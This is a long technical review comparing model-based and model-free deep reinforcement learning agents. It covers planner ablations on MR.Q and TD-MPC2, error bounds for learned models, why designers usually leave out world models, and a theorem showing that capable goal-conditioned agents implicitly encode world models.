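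These results contradict the claim that model-based agents always need less data, since a model-free agent was ahead after a modest number of steps on 61 robot tasks. They have little bearing on final return because the training runs were short. The Atari runs lasted 10 million frames, while researchers have often trained Atari agents for 200 million. MR.Q also beat PPO on every benchmark, but short runs particularly disadvantage PPO because it discards its data after a few updates. PPO's best-known successes, such as those in team video games, used vast amounts of experience.

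The choice of environments also affects the comparison. Fujimoto and colleagues say that MR.Q is not equipped for tasks where rewards are very hard to find or where the current observation isn't enough to choose a good action. DreamerV3's recurrent model can retain information from earlier observations, so tests with more hidden information might favour it.

*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, February 2026) presents ULD, a successor to MR.Q by different researchers. Its architecture, losses and theorems closely resemble MR.Q's. Acharjee and Ravindran tested ULD on 80 environments from the same four benchmarks. In their summary, ULD scores 0.97 on Gym, compared with 0.92 for TD-MPC2 and 0.76 for DreamerV3. On Atari, ULD scores 0.94 and DreamerV3 scores 1.00.

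The ULD results broadly agree with the MR.Q results, but they add less independent support than the number of environments suggests. The summary leaves out MR.Q, the most obvious agent to compare with ULD. It also describes all scores as normalised to TD3, which is suited to continuous actions and is not a natural baseline for Atari. In a later comparison by other researchers, TD-MPC2 scored less than a third as high as MR.Q on Gym, so the small gap between ULD and TD-MPC2 needs an explanation.

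### Adding and removing a planner

If prediction helps mainly by improving the representation, decision-time planning might add little. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by adding TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removing it from TD-MPC2. The two agents suit this experiment because MR.Q already learns everything the planner needs, including a latent transition function and a reward predictor. The MR.Q paper's lead author is also a joint lead author of this study.

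The planner made MR.Q worse on all 12 Control Suite tasks tested and on four of the five Gym tasks. On the task of making a simulated humanoid stand up, MR.Q's return fell from 868 to 111 out of a possible 1,000. The same planner raised TD-MPC2's return on 11 of the 12 Control Suite tasks but lowered it on four of the five Gym tasks.

Model accuracy doesn't explain the difference. In a task where a simulated dog had to run, MR.Q's model predicted both the next latent states and the value of a short sequence of actions more accurately than TD-MPC2's. Even so, the planner lowered MR.Q's return by 208 and raised TD-MPC2's by 23. This evidence is incomplete because the researchers measured accuracy on the behaviour of fully trained agents. A planner also considers actions that the agent would rarely take, and MuZero's model was least accurate for those actions.

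A perfect model wouldn't guarantee success either. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of A actions moves the agent forward and all the others lead to a dead end. A planner samples m random sequences of n actions and looks for one that avoids the dead end. Its chance of finding one is:

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

If a planner randomly samples 1,000 sequences from 10 possible actions, the chance that the best sequence is among them is about 63% for sequences of three actions and about one in ten million for sequences of ten. An agent with correct Q-values would take the right action every time. Real planners use a policy network to suggest sequences, which reduces the problem, but the example helps explain why TD-MPC2 looks only three steps ahead.

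The researchers' main explanation for MR.Q's losses is overestimation. When a planner chooses the actions, the critic still calculates its targets using the action the policy network would take next. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of that action. An agent without a planner will soon try it, get a lower return than predicted, and correct the estimate. If a planner chooses a different action, the agent may never try the overestimated one, and the inflated value spreads to earlier states. Adding the planner to MR.Q increased overestimation in nearly every environment. Overestimation was lowest in Ant, a four-legged walking task and the only one where the planner helped.

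The modified agent, MRS.Q, plans with ten critics and always uses their lowest estimate. The table gives average scores after a million environment steps. Gym scores are relative to TD3, and the others are returns divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, with or without controllable hands. BMPC is a version of TD-MPC2 whose policy network learns to imitate the planner.

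| Agent | Planner | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q is far ahead of MR.Q on HumanoidBench with hands, about level with it on Gym and slightly behind on the Control Suite. The improvement on HumanoidBench may not be due to planning alone, because MRS.Q also has more critics and several other changes. The comparison doesn't include an agent with ten critics and no planner, which would separate the effect of planning from that of the extra critics. There is better evidence that planning helps on the tasks with hands, since even the unmodified planner raised MR.Q's score there from 0.31 to 0.38.

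### Why estimates of planning's value differ

Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2 depends on its planner much more than Chang and colleagues' results suggest. They let the policy network in trained TD-MPC2 agents choose the actions alone. The average return on their Control Suite tasks fell from 657 to 367. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the success rate fell from 67% to 38%. In Chang and colleagues' results, the corresponding change averages only about 91 points over 12 Control Suite tasks.

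The two teams chose different tasks, and they may also have removed the planner at different times. Spieler and Behnke removed it after training, so the policy network had to choose the agent's actions, which it had never done before. In Chang and colleagues' version, the policy network apparently chose the actions during training too, so it could learn from its mistakes. Removing a planner after training measures how much the finished agent relies on it, not how well designers could do without one.

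When Spieler and Behnke removed the planner from trained BMPC agents on six tasks with image inputs, the average return fell only from 504 to 487, well within the variation between training runs. BMPC's policy network had learned to do most of what the planner did. Planning may still have contributed a great deal during training by giving the policy network good actions to imitate.

In *D2 Actor Critic*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to match TD-MPC2 without a model. Their agent, D2AC, has a policy network that refines random noise into an action over several steps. Training adjusts each step towards actions the critic rates more highly. The critic predicts a probability for each of a range of possible returns, instead of just the average. To limit overestimation, D2AC trains two critics and uses the one that predicts lower returns for its targets.

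On 12 Control Suite tasks, with equal numbers of environment steps, D2AC came within 5% of TD-MPC2's return on eight and exceeded it on four. It did especially well at making the dog walk and the humanoid stand. TD-MPC2's model-free component did much worse than the full agent. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that TD-MPC2 relies heavily on its planner.

That inference is too strong because the component they tested, essentially SAC with an improved critic, lacks the model as well as the planner. It also loses any benefit to its representation from learning to predict. This benefit can matter, since MR.Q did considerably worse on most benchmarks without its predictive losses. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of the model and planner. Chang and colleagues come closer to isolating the planner's value.

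The choice of benchmark accounts for more of the disagreement. Neither Spieler and Behnke nor Zhang and colleagues report results on the Gym tasks, where the planner usually made TD-MPC2 perform worse. In several of those tasks, an episode ends as soon as the robot falls over. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation does more damage when episodes can end early.

All three studies are compatible with the view that, on the Control Suite, planning can greatly improve an agent with a weak policy network, but a well-trained policy network can do nearly as well alone. MR.Q's score of 0.84, for example, is close to BMPC's 0.86. Planning looks more useful on HumanoidBench, although the evidence there comes mostly from one team. None of these experiments covers games such as chess and Go, where search has been much more important. Zhang and colleagues expect that planning would improve D2AC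 further.

### Computing time

The difference in computing time is much clearer. Chang and colleagues trained several agents on the same hardware for a million steps of HalfCheetah, a Gym running task:

| Agent | Training time |
|---|---|
| MR.Q | 10 hours |
| MR.Q with ten critics | 16 hours |
| TD-MPC2 | 45 hours |
| MRS.Q | 53 hours |

Most of the extra time goes on planning. Giving MR.Q more critics adds six hours, and changing that agent into MRS.Q adds another 37. Zhang and colleagues report a similar advantage for D2AC. On a task where the dog has to trot, D2AC had made substantial progress within 24 hours, when TD-MPC2 had barely begun to improve.

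A planner that evaluates the model less often isn't necessarily much faster or as effective. Dream-MPC needs far fewer model evaluations per action than BMPC's usual planner, but on a simple task it took 18.15 milliseconds to choose an action, against 18.77 for the usual planner. A graphics processor can evaluate hundreds of action sequences in parallel, so the number of evaluations is a poor guide to the time they take. On the Control Suite, removing the original planner from trained TD-MPC2 agents lost 290 points, and replacing it with Dream-MPC recovered only 66 of them. Spieler and Behnke attribute this to TD-MPC2's weak policy network, which supplies the candidate actions Dream-MPC starts from.

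### Transfer to new tasks

MR.Q's success across 118 environments shows that the same algorithm and settings work widely. But MR.Q started from scratch in each environment, so the results are not evidence that an agent trained in one can act well in another.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where the agent has to reach a goal without a predator catching it. They trained each agent for 50,000 steps on one map, then measured how often it survived on a map it had never encountered.

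| Agent | Survival on the training map | Survival on the new map |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 72.3% | 62.4% |
| SAC | 86.4% | 76.0% |
| D2AC | 87.1% | 90.7% |

The survival rates of TD-MPC2 and SAC both fell by about 10 percentage points, so TD-MPC2's model gave it no visible advantage. D2AC improved slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that D2AC had explored more of the training map and learned more varied routes, but this is a guess because there was only one pair of maps.

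A world model is also unlikely to help much in this test. Changing the map changes where actions lead, so a model that has learned the first map's walls may mislead a planner on the second. Deep model-based agents often failed the moved-reward test too, even though a world model should be most useful when the rewards change and the environment stays the same.

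## Why most agents are built without a model module

### How common model-free agents are

Nobody seems to have counted model-free agents across all of deep reinforcement learning. The claim that most agents are model-free is based on counts in a few fields and, elsewhere, on the judgement of people who know the literature.

The most useful count comes from robotics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on robots, nearly all of which had shown some success in the real world, and records whether each paper's designers learned all or part of the transition function from data. The designers learned a model in 27 of the 149 papers listed in its tables and didn't in the other 122, or 82%.

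The share of model-free agents could be a little higher than that, because some of the 27 learned only part of a model, such as how a motor responds to a command, and used it to make a simulator more realistic for a model-free agent. It could also be a little lower, because two of the 122 appear in the survey's list of robots that plan their actions and so may be model-based in the sense used here. That list includes only nine of the 149 papers.

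In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) examined about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that more than 80% relied on model-free methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) gives no figure but reports that researchers in that field rarely adopt model-based methods, except in testing Android apps.

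For deep reinforcement learning in general, the evidence also rests on judgement. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls model-free algorithms the foundation of the field, and *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) says the field has traditionally relied on them. Both agree with the counts, but published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies use. The claim that most agents are model-free is well supported for robotics and simulated driving, and plausible elsewhere.

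### Learning to act without learning to predict

The simplest reason to leave out a model module is that methods such as Q-learning and policy gradients can improve an agent's return without one. Tang and colleagues note that model-free methods tend to be superior when a good policy is easier to learn than a good model. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) suggests that this may be the case in highly complex domains. For example, a robot can learn the right direction and force for pushing a stapler across a table without learning to predict how the shadows will move.

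The usual objection to leaving out a model is that the agent then needs more experience to learn. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares two experiments in which a robot learned to stack Lego blocks. A model-free method needed a little over two hours of practice, while a model-based one needed about ten minutes. The gap narrows when the starting position varies. The model-based method trained a separate local policy for each starting position, so the data it needed grew in proportion to the number of positions, whereas a model-free agent could learn from all of them together. The model-based method also generally required accurate measurements of the objects' positions, which are easier to get in a laboratory than in a home.

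How much data a model saves also depends on how hard the model is to learn. Rawat ran several agents for 3,000 steps in a version of Sutton's maze whose only opening moved partway through. A Dyna agent with a table for its model and 50 hypothetical steps per real step reached the goal 52 times on average, against 3.5 for plain Q-learning. An agent whose model was a small neural network reached it only 4 times. The network had to learn from scratch what a table can record after a single visit, but that agent also planned less often and used a different learning rule, so the network may not account for the whole difference.

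D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, made a fairer comparison on simulated robots. They compared TD3, a model-free algorithm, updating its networks ten times per real step, with a Dyna version of TD3 that made the same number of updates using transitions from a learned model. The Dyna version was no better overall. They concluded that model-based learning has no intrinsic advantage in sample efficiency, and that the result depends on the environment and the algorithm. This agrees with van Hasselt and colleagues' findings on Atari.

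A better argument for the module is that a designer can reuse it. Ibarz and colleagues describe visual foresight, in which a robot arm handled objects in a bin without supervision while a network learned to predict its camera images. The network learned only from images and actions, not rewards. A person could then specify a goal, for instance by showing an image of the desired result, and the robot planned how to reach it. Researchers used this approach to put an apple on a plate, turn a stapler around, fold shorts and cover an object with a towel. Each set of tasks needed only one learned model, whereas a model-free agent would typically have needed training on each task.

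This advantage is large, but it matters only to a designer who has many tasks. A designer with one task and one reward function, as in most benchmarks, has little reason to build a reusable model.

### How model errors compound

Small errors in a model can add up to a large error in the predicted return. To see how large, suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the current state and action. The highest possible return is then 1 + gamma + gamma² + …, which equals 1/(1 − gamma), or 100 when gamma is 0.99.

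Suppose also that the model's total-variation error is at most ε at every step, meaning that the probabilities the model and the environment assign to any set of next states differ by at most ε. Then, if both start from the same state and action, one can sample their next states jointly so that they differ with probability at most ε.

The derivation then takes three steps:

1. After t steps, the probability that the model and the environment have parted is at most tε. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this in the form min(1, Hε) for H steps, since a probability can't exceed 1.
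2. Until they part, they give the same rewards. Afterwards, their rewards can differ by at most 1. The model's expected reward after t steps is therefore wrong by at most tε.
3. That reward counts towards the return with a weight of gammaᵗ, so the errors add up to:

error in value ≤ Σ gammaᵗ · t · ε = gamma · ε / (1 − gamma)²

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh in 2002. One factor of 1/(1 − gamma) comes from the length of time over which rewards count. The other appears because the model's errors accumulate before the later rewards arrive.

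The bound is slightly loose even under its own assumptions. The model's trajectory matches the environment's for t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the probability that they have diverged by then is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is less than tε for t > 1. The table shows both versions of the bound for a gamma of 0.99, where values range from 0 to 100.

| Error per step, ε | Largest error in value, using tε | Largest error in value, using 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ |
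|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |

A model that is off by one part in a thousand at each step can therefore produce an estimate of a policy's value that is wrong by nearly a tenth of the whole scale. At one part in a hundred, the standard bound permits almost any error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves on the standard bound, as the last column does. Its bound grows less than proportionally with the transition error and is provably tight.

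Even a tight bound describes the worst case, in which every error leads to the most misleading state available. The actual effect can be much smaller. In the four-state environment, the false table that swaps the results of "left" and "right" has a total-variation error of 1 at S, the largest possible, yet every value computed from it is correct.

Designers can also avoid long rollouts. A one-step rollout from a real, stored state goes wrong with probability at most ε, and the critic's estimate covers everything after that step. D'Oro and Jaśkowski's own agent, MAGE, uses one-step rollouts for this reason. It also uses an ensemble of eight models to limit the effect of any one model's errors. Ensembles help because separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes, but an ensemble can't remove a mistake that all its networks share.

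Estimating values directly avoids multiplying the transition error by the number of steps, which *Predict the Reward, Not the World* presents as an advantage. The paper compares ways of choosing among candidates with values between 0 and 1. If a direct predictor is never off by more than some amount, the candidate it ranks highest is worse than the best one by at most twice that amount. If a predictor instead simulates 50 steps with a transition error (ε) of 0.01 per step, the simulation alone can add as much as 0.5 to the error in each value.

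This argument assumes that the direct predictor is accurate, but a model-free agent has to learn to predict accurately. Q-learning builds each target from the agent's own estimates, so errors pass from one state to another. If every target is wrong by up to δ, the Q-values can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − gamma), or 100δ when gamma is 0.99. A model's transition errors compound too, and can do so more severely because the bound on the resulting value error contains a second factor of 1/(1 − gamma).

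### Policies that exploit the model

The bound applies to a fixed policy. Model errors do more harm when an agent uses the model to choose a policy, because the agent will favour policies whose returns the model overestimates.

Suppose a planner compares 512 plans, each with a true value of 50. The model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 65, but the agent will still get 50 from it. The overestimate does no harm here because all the plans are equally good. When plans differ, the planner may pass over a good plan for a bad one that the model greatly overestimates, and this becomes more likely as it considers more plans.

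The Doom agent that learned to stop monsters from firing inside its model was exploiting the model's errors. Visual foresight had the same problem. Ibarz and colleagues report that the visual foresight planner could exploit inaccuracies in both the model and the reward function, which made performance inconsistent. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that helps explain why. This version measures the model's error only on the data used to learn it, then adds a term for how far the new policy differs from the policy that collected the data. Improving the policy inside the model usually increases that difference, so the guarantee weakens as training proceeds.

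One remedy is to keep testing the policy in the real environment. If the policy relies on an error in the model, running it will usually expose the error and provide the data to correct it. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) notes that model errors often degrade a policy on the real system, but that designers typically keep updating the model as the agent acts. This works well in a video game but is less attractive when the first real test of a mistaken policy could break a robot.

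Model-free agents have the same problem if they train in a simulator, as most of the robots in Tang and colleagues' survey did. A simulator's physics is also only approximately right, and a policy can come to depend on its flaws. Robotics researchers therefore vary physical parameters such as friction and mass during training, so that the policy can't rely on one exact value. The risk of exploitation is a strong reason to learn from real transitions but a much weaker reason to replace a learned model with a hand-written one.

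### Better predictions and worse control

Designers train a model to predict the next state, but they want the agent to earn a high return, and more accurate predictions don't always lead to a higher return. Lambert and colleagues named this problem "objective mismatch" in their 2020 paper *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

A model with lower prediction error can be worse for planning. For example, one model for a self-driving car might be wrong about 50 of 1,000 test transitions, all on an empty road, while another is wrong about only 10, all just before a collision. A planner would do better with the first model. Similarly, in Chang and colleagues' experiments, adding a planner hurt the agent with the more accurate model.

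Designers can respond with what Rawat calls a value-aware loss, which penalises a model for errors that affect values rather than for every error in the next observation. MuZero's loss is similar, and it makes the model harder to read, as described earlier.

Model-free agents also have a mismatch, which D'Oro and Jaśkowski used a model to fix. In algorithms such as TD3, the critic learns to predict the return, but the actor learns from the slope of that prediction, which shows whether a slightly different action would be better. A critic can be nearly right about the return and still have the wrong slope, just as a road can stay close to sea level while every part of it is steep.

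MAGE therefore trains its critic to get the slope right as well. Recorded transitions don't show how a small change in the action would change the next state, so MAGE uses its learned transition function to work this out. Over the first 100,000 steps, it learned at least as fast as TD3, the ten-update version of TD3 and the Dyna version on every simulated task tested. Because the Dyna version also had a model, the improvement seems to come from how MAGE uses its model. Objective mismatch therefore calls for care about what a model is used for, but it isn't a decisive reason to leave the model out.

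### Cheap experience from simulators

A model's main attraction is that it saves real experience. This matters little if experience costs almost nothing.

PPO wastes data, but this hardly matters when a simulator can produce data quickly. A real robot that makes 50 decisions a second needs more than five hours to take a million steps, while a simulator running 4,000 copies of it at normal speed needs five seconds. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor and trained them with PPO. Training took less than four minutes for a policy that walks on flat ground and twenty minutes for one that walks on uneven ground.

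In 105 of the 149 papers in Tang and colleagues' tables, researchers trained a policy entirely in simulation and then used it on a real robot without further learning. Tang and colleagues report that this works particularly well for walking and navigation, where the physics is fairly stable and easy to simulate. It has been less successful for varied manipulation tasks, and physical interaction with people is even harder to simulate.

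Simulation can't fully explain why agents are built without models. The same tables list about 30 papers in which robots learned without any simulator. Experience was hard to collect in these cases, so a learned model should have been most useful, yet the robots learned one in only about one in five of the papers. More than half of the papers that involved handling objects used human demonstrations or other expert help. When data was scarce, designers apparently often preferred to show the robot what to do rather than build a model.

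A simulator is itself a world model, and often a readable one, since people wrote its rules. Many "model-free" robots are trained in simulators, and so with an explicit transition function, but the deployed robot doesn't include that function. Reading the simulator wouldn't reveal what the robot's network has learned, just as the rules of chess don't reveal what AlphaZero's network has learned.

### The cost of building and running a module

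A model module also adds work. Rawat points out that the three components of Ha and Schmidhuber's agent each have their own loss, optimiser and supply of data, and a designer has to get all of them right. Delavari and colleagues say model-free methods dominate driving research mainly because they are easy to implement and give reliable results. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) likewise says designers often choose such methods because they are simple to set up and adjust, even though they may learn less efficiently from limited data. The module also takes computing time, especially if the agent plans with it before every action.

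Designers will use much more data to keep an algorithm simple. Ibarz and colleagues compare on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's experience, with off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which can reuse old data. Standard on-policy methods can need about ten times as much experience, though careful tuning can reduce this to two or three times on some tasks. They think that on-policy methods' ease of use, stability and tolerance of poorly chosen settings can justify the extra data. Both kinds of algorithm are model-free, so choosing between them doesn't involve a world model, but the comparison suggests that designers who would collect that much more data to avoid tuning one network won't readily add another.

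Simplicity is a weaker reason to leave out a model module than it used to be. A designer can now use DreamerV3's module, for example, without tuning it for each task. Model-free deep reinforcement learning is also difficult. Rawat describes its algorithms as sensitive to their settings and starting conditions, and warns that small implementation details can determine whether one works at all. Mature model-based and model-free software packages may take similar effort to use, although the model-based one will probably still take longer to run.

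### No reason concerns inspection

Designers leave out the model module because they expect a higher return, a shorter training run or less work. These reasons don't depend on whether a person can read what the agent has learned, so they would still apply if every world model came with a perfect written explanation of its predictions.

Researchers' evaluations of agents reflect these priorities. The common measures in the driving papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed are success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and an overall driving score. Tang and colleagues classify robots by what they can do, how the designers framed the problem, which methods they used and how well the robots worked in the real world. Neither scheme covers whether anyone can find out what an agent expects to happen. Delavari and colleagues list the interpretability of learned strategies among the field's challenges,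 but the common measures don't include it. In the usual comparison, an agent with a readable model ranks below one without it if its return is a few points lower.

This also means that a missing model module is not evidence that designers considered inspection and rejected it. Most designers probably never chose between a readable agent and an unreadable one. As long as they select for return, they will use model modules only when these improve performance, and any gain in readability will be a side effect.

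### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Several of these reasons have weakened for robots, mainly because designers no longer have to train a model from scratch on one robot's experience. Zidan and colleagues describe three large predictive models that companies have trained on huge amounts of data: Meta's V-JEPA 2 for robot planning, Google DeepMind's Genie for generating interactive environments, and NVIDIA's Cosmos for robots and other physical systems. A company can spread the cost of such a model over many tasks. Where nobody can write a good simulator, as with soft or cluttered objects, a learned one might provide the kind of easily obtained experience that hand-written simulators provide for walking.

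A world model for robot planning can require little robot data. Assran and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 on internet video, then adapted it with less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot's actions. Robot arms in two laboratories then picked up and placed objects by planning towards an image of the goal, without any training in those laboratories. The planning resembles visual foresight, but V-JEPA 2 predicts latent states instead of images, so people can't simply watch its predictions. Dreamer 4 provides similar evidence from video games.

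It is too early to say that model-based agents are taking over. The counts above end in 2024 and 2025, and Zidan and colleagues still list compounding errors and the move from simulation to reality among the main unsolved problems. Agents are also getting harder to classify as model-based or model-free. A company might use a learned video model to train a policy, as Dreamer does with its world model, and then install only the policy on a robot. Someone who examines the robot would find only a policy network.

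A recent result gives designers a reason to want readable models. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra) the source code of an environment, including its transition function and rewards. The agent read the code, worked out what its actions would do, and wrote a program to choose them. It could then run the program, study its failures and revise it, and every step of this practice counted as experience. The finished program ran without the language model.

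Across tasks that included StarCraft battles, grid worlds and simple physical control, these programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience. Some worked without any trial and error. Zhang, Cui and colleagues also found that the same kind of agent wrote better programs when it could see the source code.

Readability improved the return here because the coding agent could use what it read. The comparison favors the method, since the count of experience leaves out everything the language model learned in training. The method also needs source code that describes the environment correctly, which exists for a simulator but not for a kitchen. A coding agent would presumably find the latent states of V-JEPA 2 as hard to read as a person does.

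## Whether a capable agent must contain a world model

In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. An agent that can always look again has little need to store a description of its surroundings, and Brooks thought that all intelligent behaviour could come from repeated perceiving and acting. Richens and colleagues say that model-free agents capable of many tasks have largely supported this view. Their theorem, however, shows that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy encodes a world model, whether or not anyone designed it to have one.

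### The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem, from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, is an older result with a similar message. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. The paper's title claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but the theorem itself is weaker.

*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the good regulator theorem for the simplest of the regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible. Such a regulator must be a simplified copy of the system, in which one regulator state can stand for several system states. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the theorem does not cover any good regulator that is more complex than necessary.

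More basically, Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby show only that the regulator's policy must be deterministic, and then call the policy a model because it assigns an action to each state. Such a policy could even take the same action in every state. In the four-state environment, an agent that goes left from S and forward from everywhere else always finishes at G. Its policy is deterministic and regulates the outcome perfectly, but nobody could work out from it where "left" leads.

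Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator, meaning any agent that keeps its environment, or itself, within a desired set of conditions. An observer can consistently interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as it receives sensory input. But the observer chooses the interpretation, so the model is not a property of the agent alone, and it can be trivial. An observer might attribute to a very simple agent only the unchanging belief that conditions are somewhere in the range it can handle. Such a model need not help anyone predict the effects of the agent's actions.

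### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can achieve. Their agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes a goal as input and acts to reach it. The environment has no rewards. It has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that its policy is deterministic.

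A sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, now, on the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and a goal can combine several sequences with "or". In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

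The failure rate, delta, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with a delta of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The theorem requires this bound for goals up to depth n and places no conditions on the agent's architecture or training.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the transition function from the agent's choices. The four-state environment fits the proof's assumptions if G leads back to S instead of ending the episode and the agent can choose "left" or "right" in every state, though the choice matters only at S. Suppose "left" leads from S to L 70% of the time and to R otherwise, and an experimenter wants to find out how often it leads to L.

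The agent starts at G and receives an either-or goal about its next ten attempts at going left from S:

- Choose "left" now, and then reach L on at most k of the ten attempts.
- Choose "right" now, and then reach L on more than k of the ten attempts.

At G, both actions lead to S, so the opening action only commits the agent to a branch. The agent has to make the ten attempts either way and can't influence how many reach L, so it can only pick the branch that is more likely to come true.

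| k | Chance of reaching L at most k times | Chance of reaching L more than k times | Better opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The experimenter raises k from 0 and records the value at which the agent's first action changes. The best agent switches to "left" at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. The switch happens at the median number of successes, which is always close to the probability multiplied by the number of attempts. The estimate is exactly right here by luck, because an agent would also switch at k = 7 if the true probability were 0.73.

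An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place, but its delta limits how far off it can be. At k = 7, opening with "right" succeeds at most 38% of the time, while the best policy succeeds 62% of the time, so an agent with a delta of 0.1 can't open that way. An agent with a delta of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it works even if the network's weights are secret. The experimenter can inspect the result because it is a table of probabilities for states they named when writing the goals.

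However, the number of questions grows quickly. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts per goal, raising k one step at a time could take 50,000 questions. Richens and colleagues note that a binary search, which halves the range of possible values each time, needs far fewer. Here it would take about 10,000. Neither method is practical if the states are camera images.

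### How accurate the extracted model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability P̂ has the following bound:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − delta)) )

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action and one for its outcome, and the opening action adds one more, so 25 attempts correspond to a depth of 51. With n = 51 and a delta of 0.1, the error bound for P = 0.5 is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. For P = 0.01 it is √(0.0198/45), or about 0.021, which is smaller but about twice the probability itself.

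An agent may therefore not learn rare transitions. A transition with a probability of 0.01 has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so even the best agent will bet on zero occurrences, just as it would if the transition were impossible, and the estimated probability is 0 in both cases. The best agent's choices in the two cases first differ at 69 attempts, which corresponds to a depth of 139. Reducing the error bound to a tenth of the transition's probability, still with a delta of 0.1, requires a depth of about 22,000.

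Richens and colleagues find this intuitive, since an agent that is imperfect or plans over a limited horizon needs to know only the more common transitions. But it is a serious gap for an overseer, because an action's most dangerous outcome may well be rare.

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a delta of 0.9 needs about nine times the depth of an agent with a delta of 0.1 for the same bound. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that often fails at long sequences must have learned an accurate model if its failure rate stays within delta at sufficient depth.

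### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At a depth of 1, the bound involves division by zero, so it guarantees nothing. This could be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy can't be used to narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

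Suppose a myopic agent at S has the goal of being at L on the next step, and it goes left. This shows that "left" is at least as likely as "right" to lead to L. The two probabilities could be 1 and 0, 0.02 and 0.01, or equal. The agent can rank its actions without knowing how likely any outcome is, so it doesn't need a world model. Longer goals reveal more about the probabilities because they let the experimenter compare an action's probability with a number of successes instead of with another action's probability.

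### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure, which offers the agent a run of successes or a run of failures. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most 5 outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They compared the extracted probabilities with the true ones, and the table gives some of the average errors.

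| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing goal depth beyond 50 barely reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. Ten thousand random steps give an average of 100 observations of each state-action pair, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

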